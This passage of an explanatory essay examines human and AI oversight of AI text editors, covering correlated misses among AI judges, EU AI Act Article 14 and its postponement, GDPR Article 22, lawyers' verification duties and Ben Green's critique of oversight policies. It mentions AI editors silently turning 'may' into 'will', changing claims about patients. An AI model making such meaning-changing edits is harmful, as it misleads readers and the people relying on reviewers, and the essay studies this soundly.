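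Two checks that miss the same errors also protect less than their separate scores suggest. If each misses 20% of harmful edits, 4% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 20% do when both miss the same ones. All four of Kaliutau's judges did worse on rewrites, so adding another AI judge with the same instructions may not help much. An AI check can detect that "may" has become "will", but it can't determine which word is right without the pilot's results.

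### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output.

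These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The first date covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* notes, including hiring, credit scoring and some uses in education.

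Most routine editing falls outside these rules. Even within the areas in Annex III, the Act exempts some systems that only improve work a person has already done. One of its examples is software that improves the language of an existing document, including its professional tone. An AI editor that changes "may" to "will" to make a sentence sound more confident could fit that description, even though the edit changes a claim about patients.

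Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A company therefore can't avoid the rule just by having someone click "approve". The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. These rules could cover an AI's change to someone's credit record if the change leads to a refused loan, but not an ordinary edit to a report.

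Lawyers have a stricter duty because they are responsible for what they file, whichever tool produced it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. In the *Noland* case described earlier, the California court said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation. Running a brief through three more AI tools doesn't meet that duty. Making lawyers responsible doesn't give them more time to check when they are tired.

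### Do oversight rules work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

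Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the justification and evidence. The same test would be useful for a company that relies on employees to approve AI edits.

One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Mitchell and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that overseers need competence, a wish to do the job well and a position that rewards them for it. They add that nobody who benefits from approving a system's output should oversee that system. The clinic report's author might fail that test, since they probably hope the new schedule works. The airport and mammogram studies also show that trained people can find rare problems during ordinary work.

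Another partial reply to Green's criticism is that Article 14 requires systems that people can understand and interrupt, as well as someone's presence. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, but Röttger and colleagues' warnings about AI's effects didn't reliably change how people edited. An overseer could have every power that the Act requires and still approve the suggested "will".

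Green's demand for evidence would deal with this directly, but it could be expensive. A hospital chain might be able to plant 250 errors and publish its reviewers' detection rate. A small clinic that edits a few reports a year could not, and would have to rely on tests that the toolmaker or someone else had run on other people's documents.
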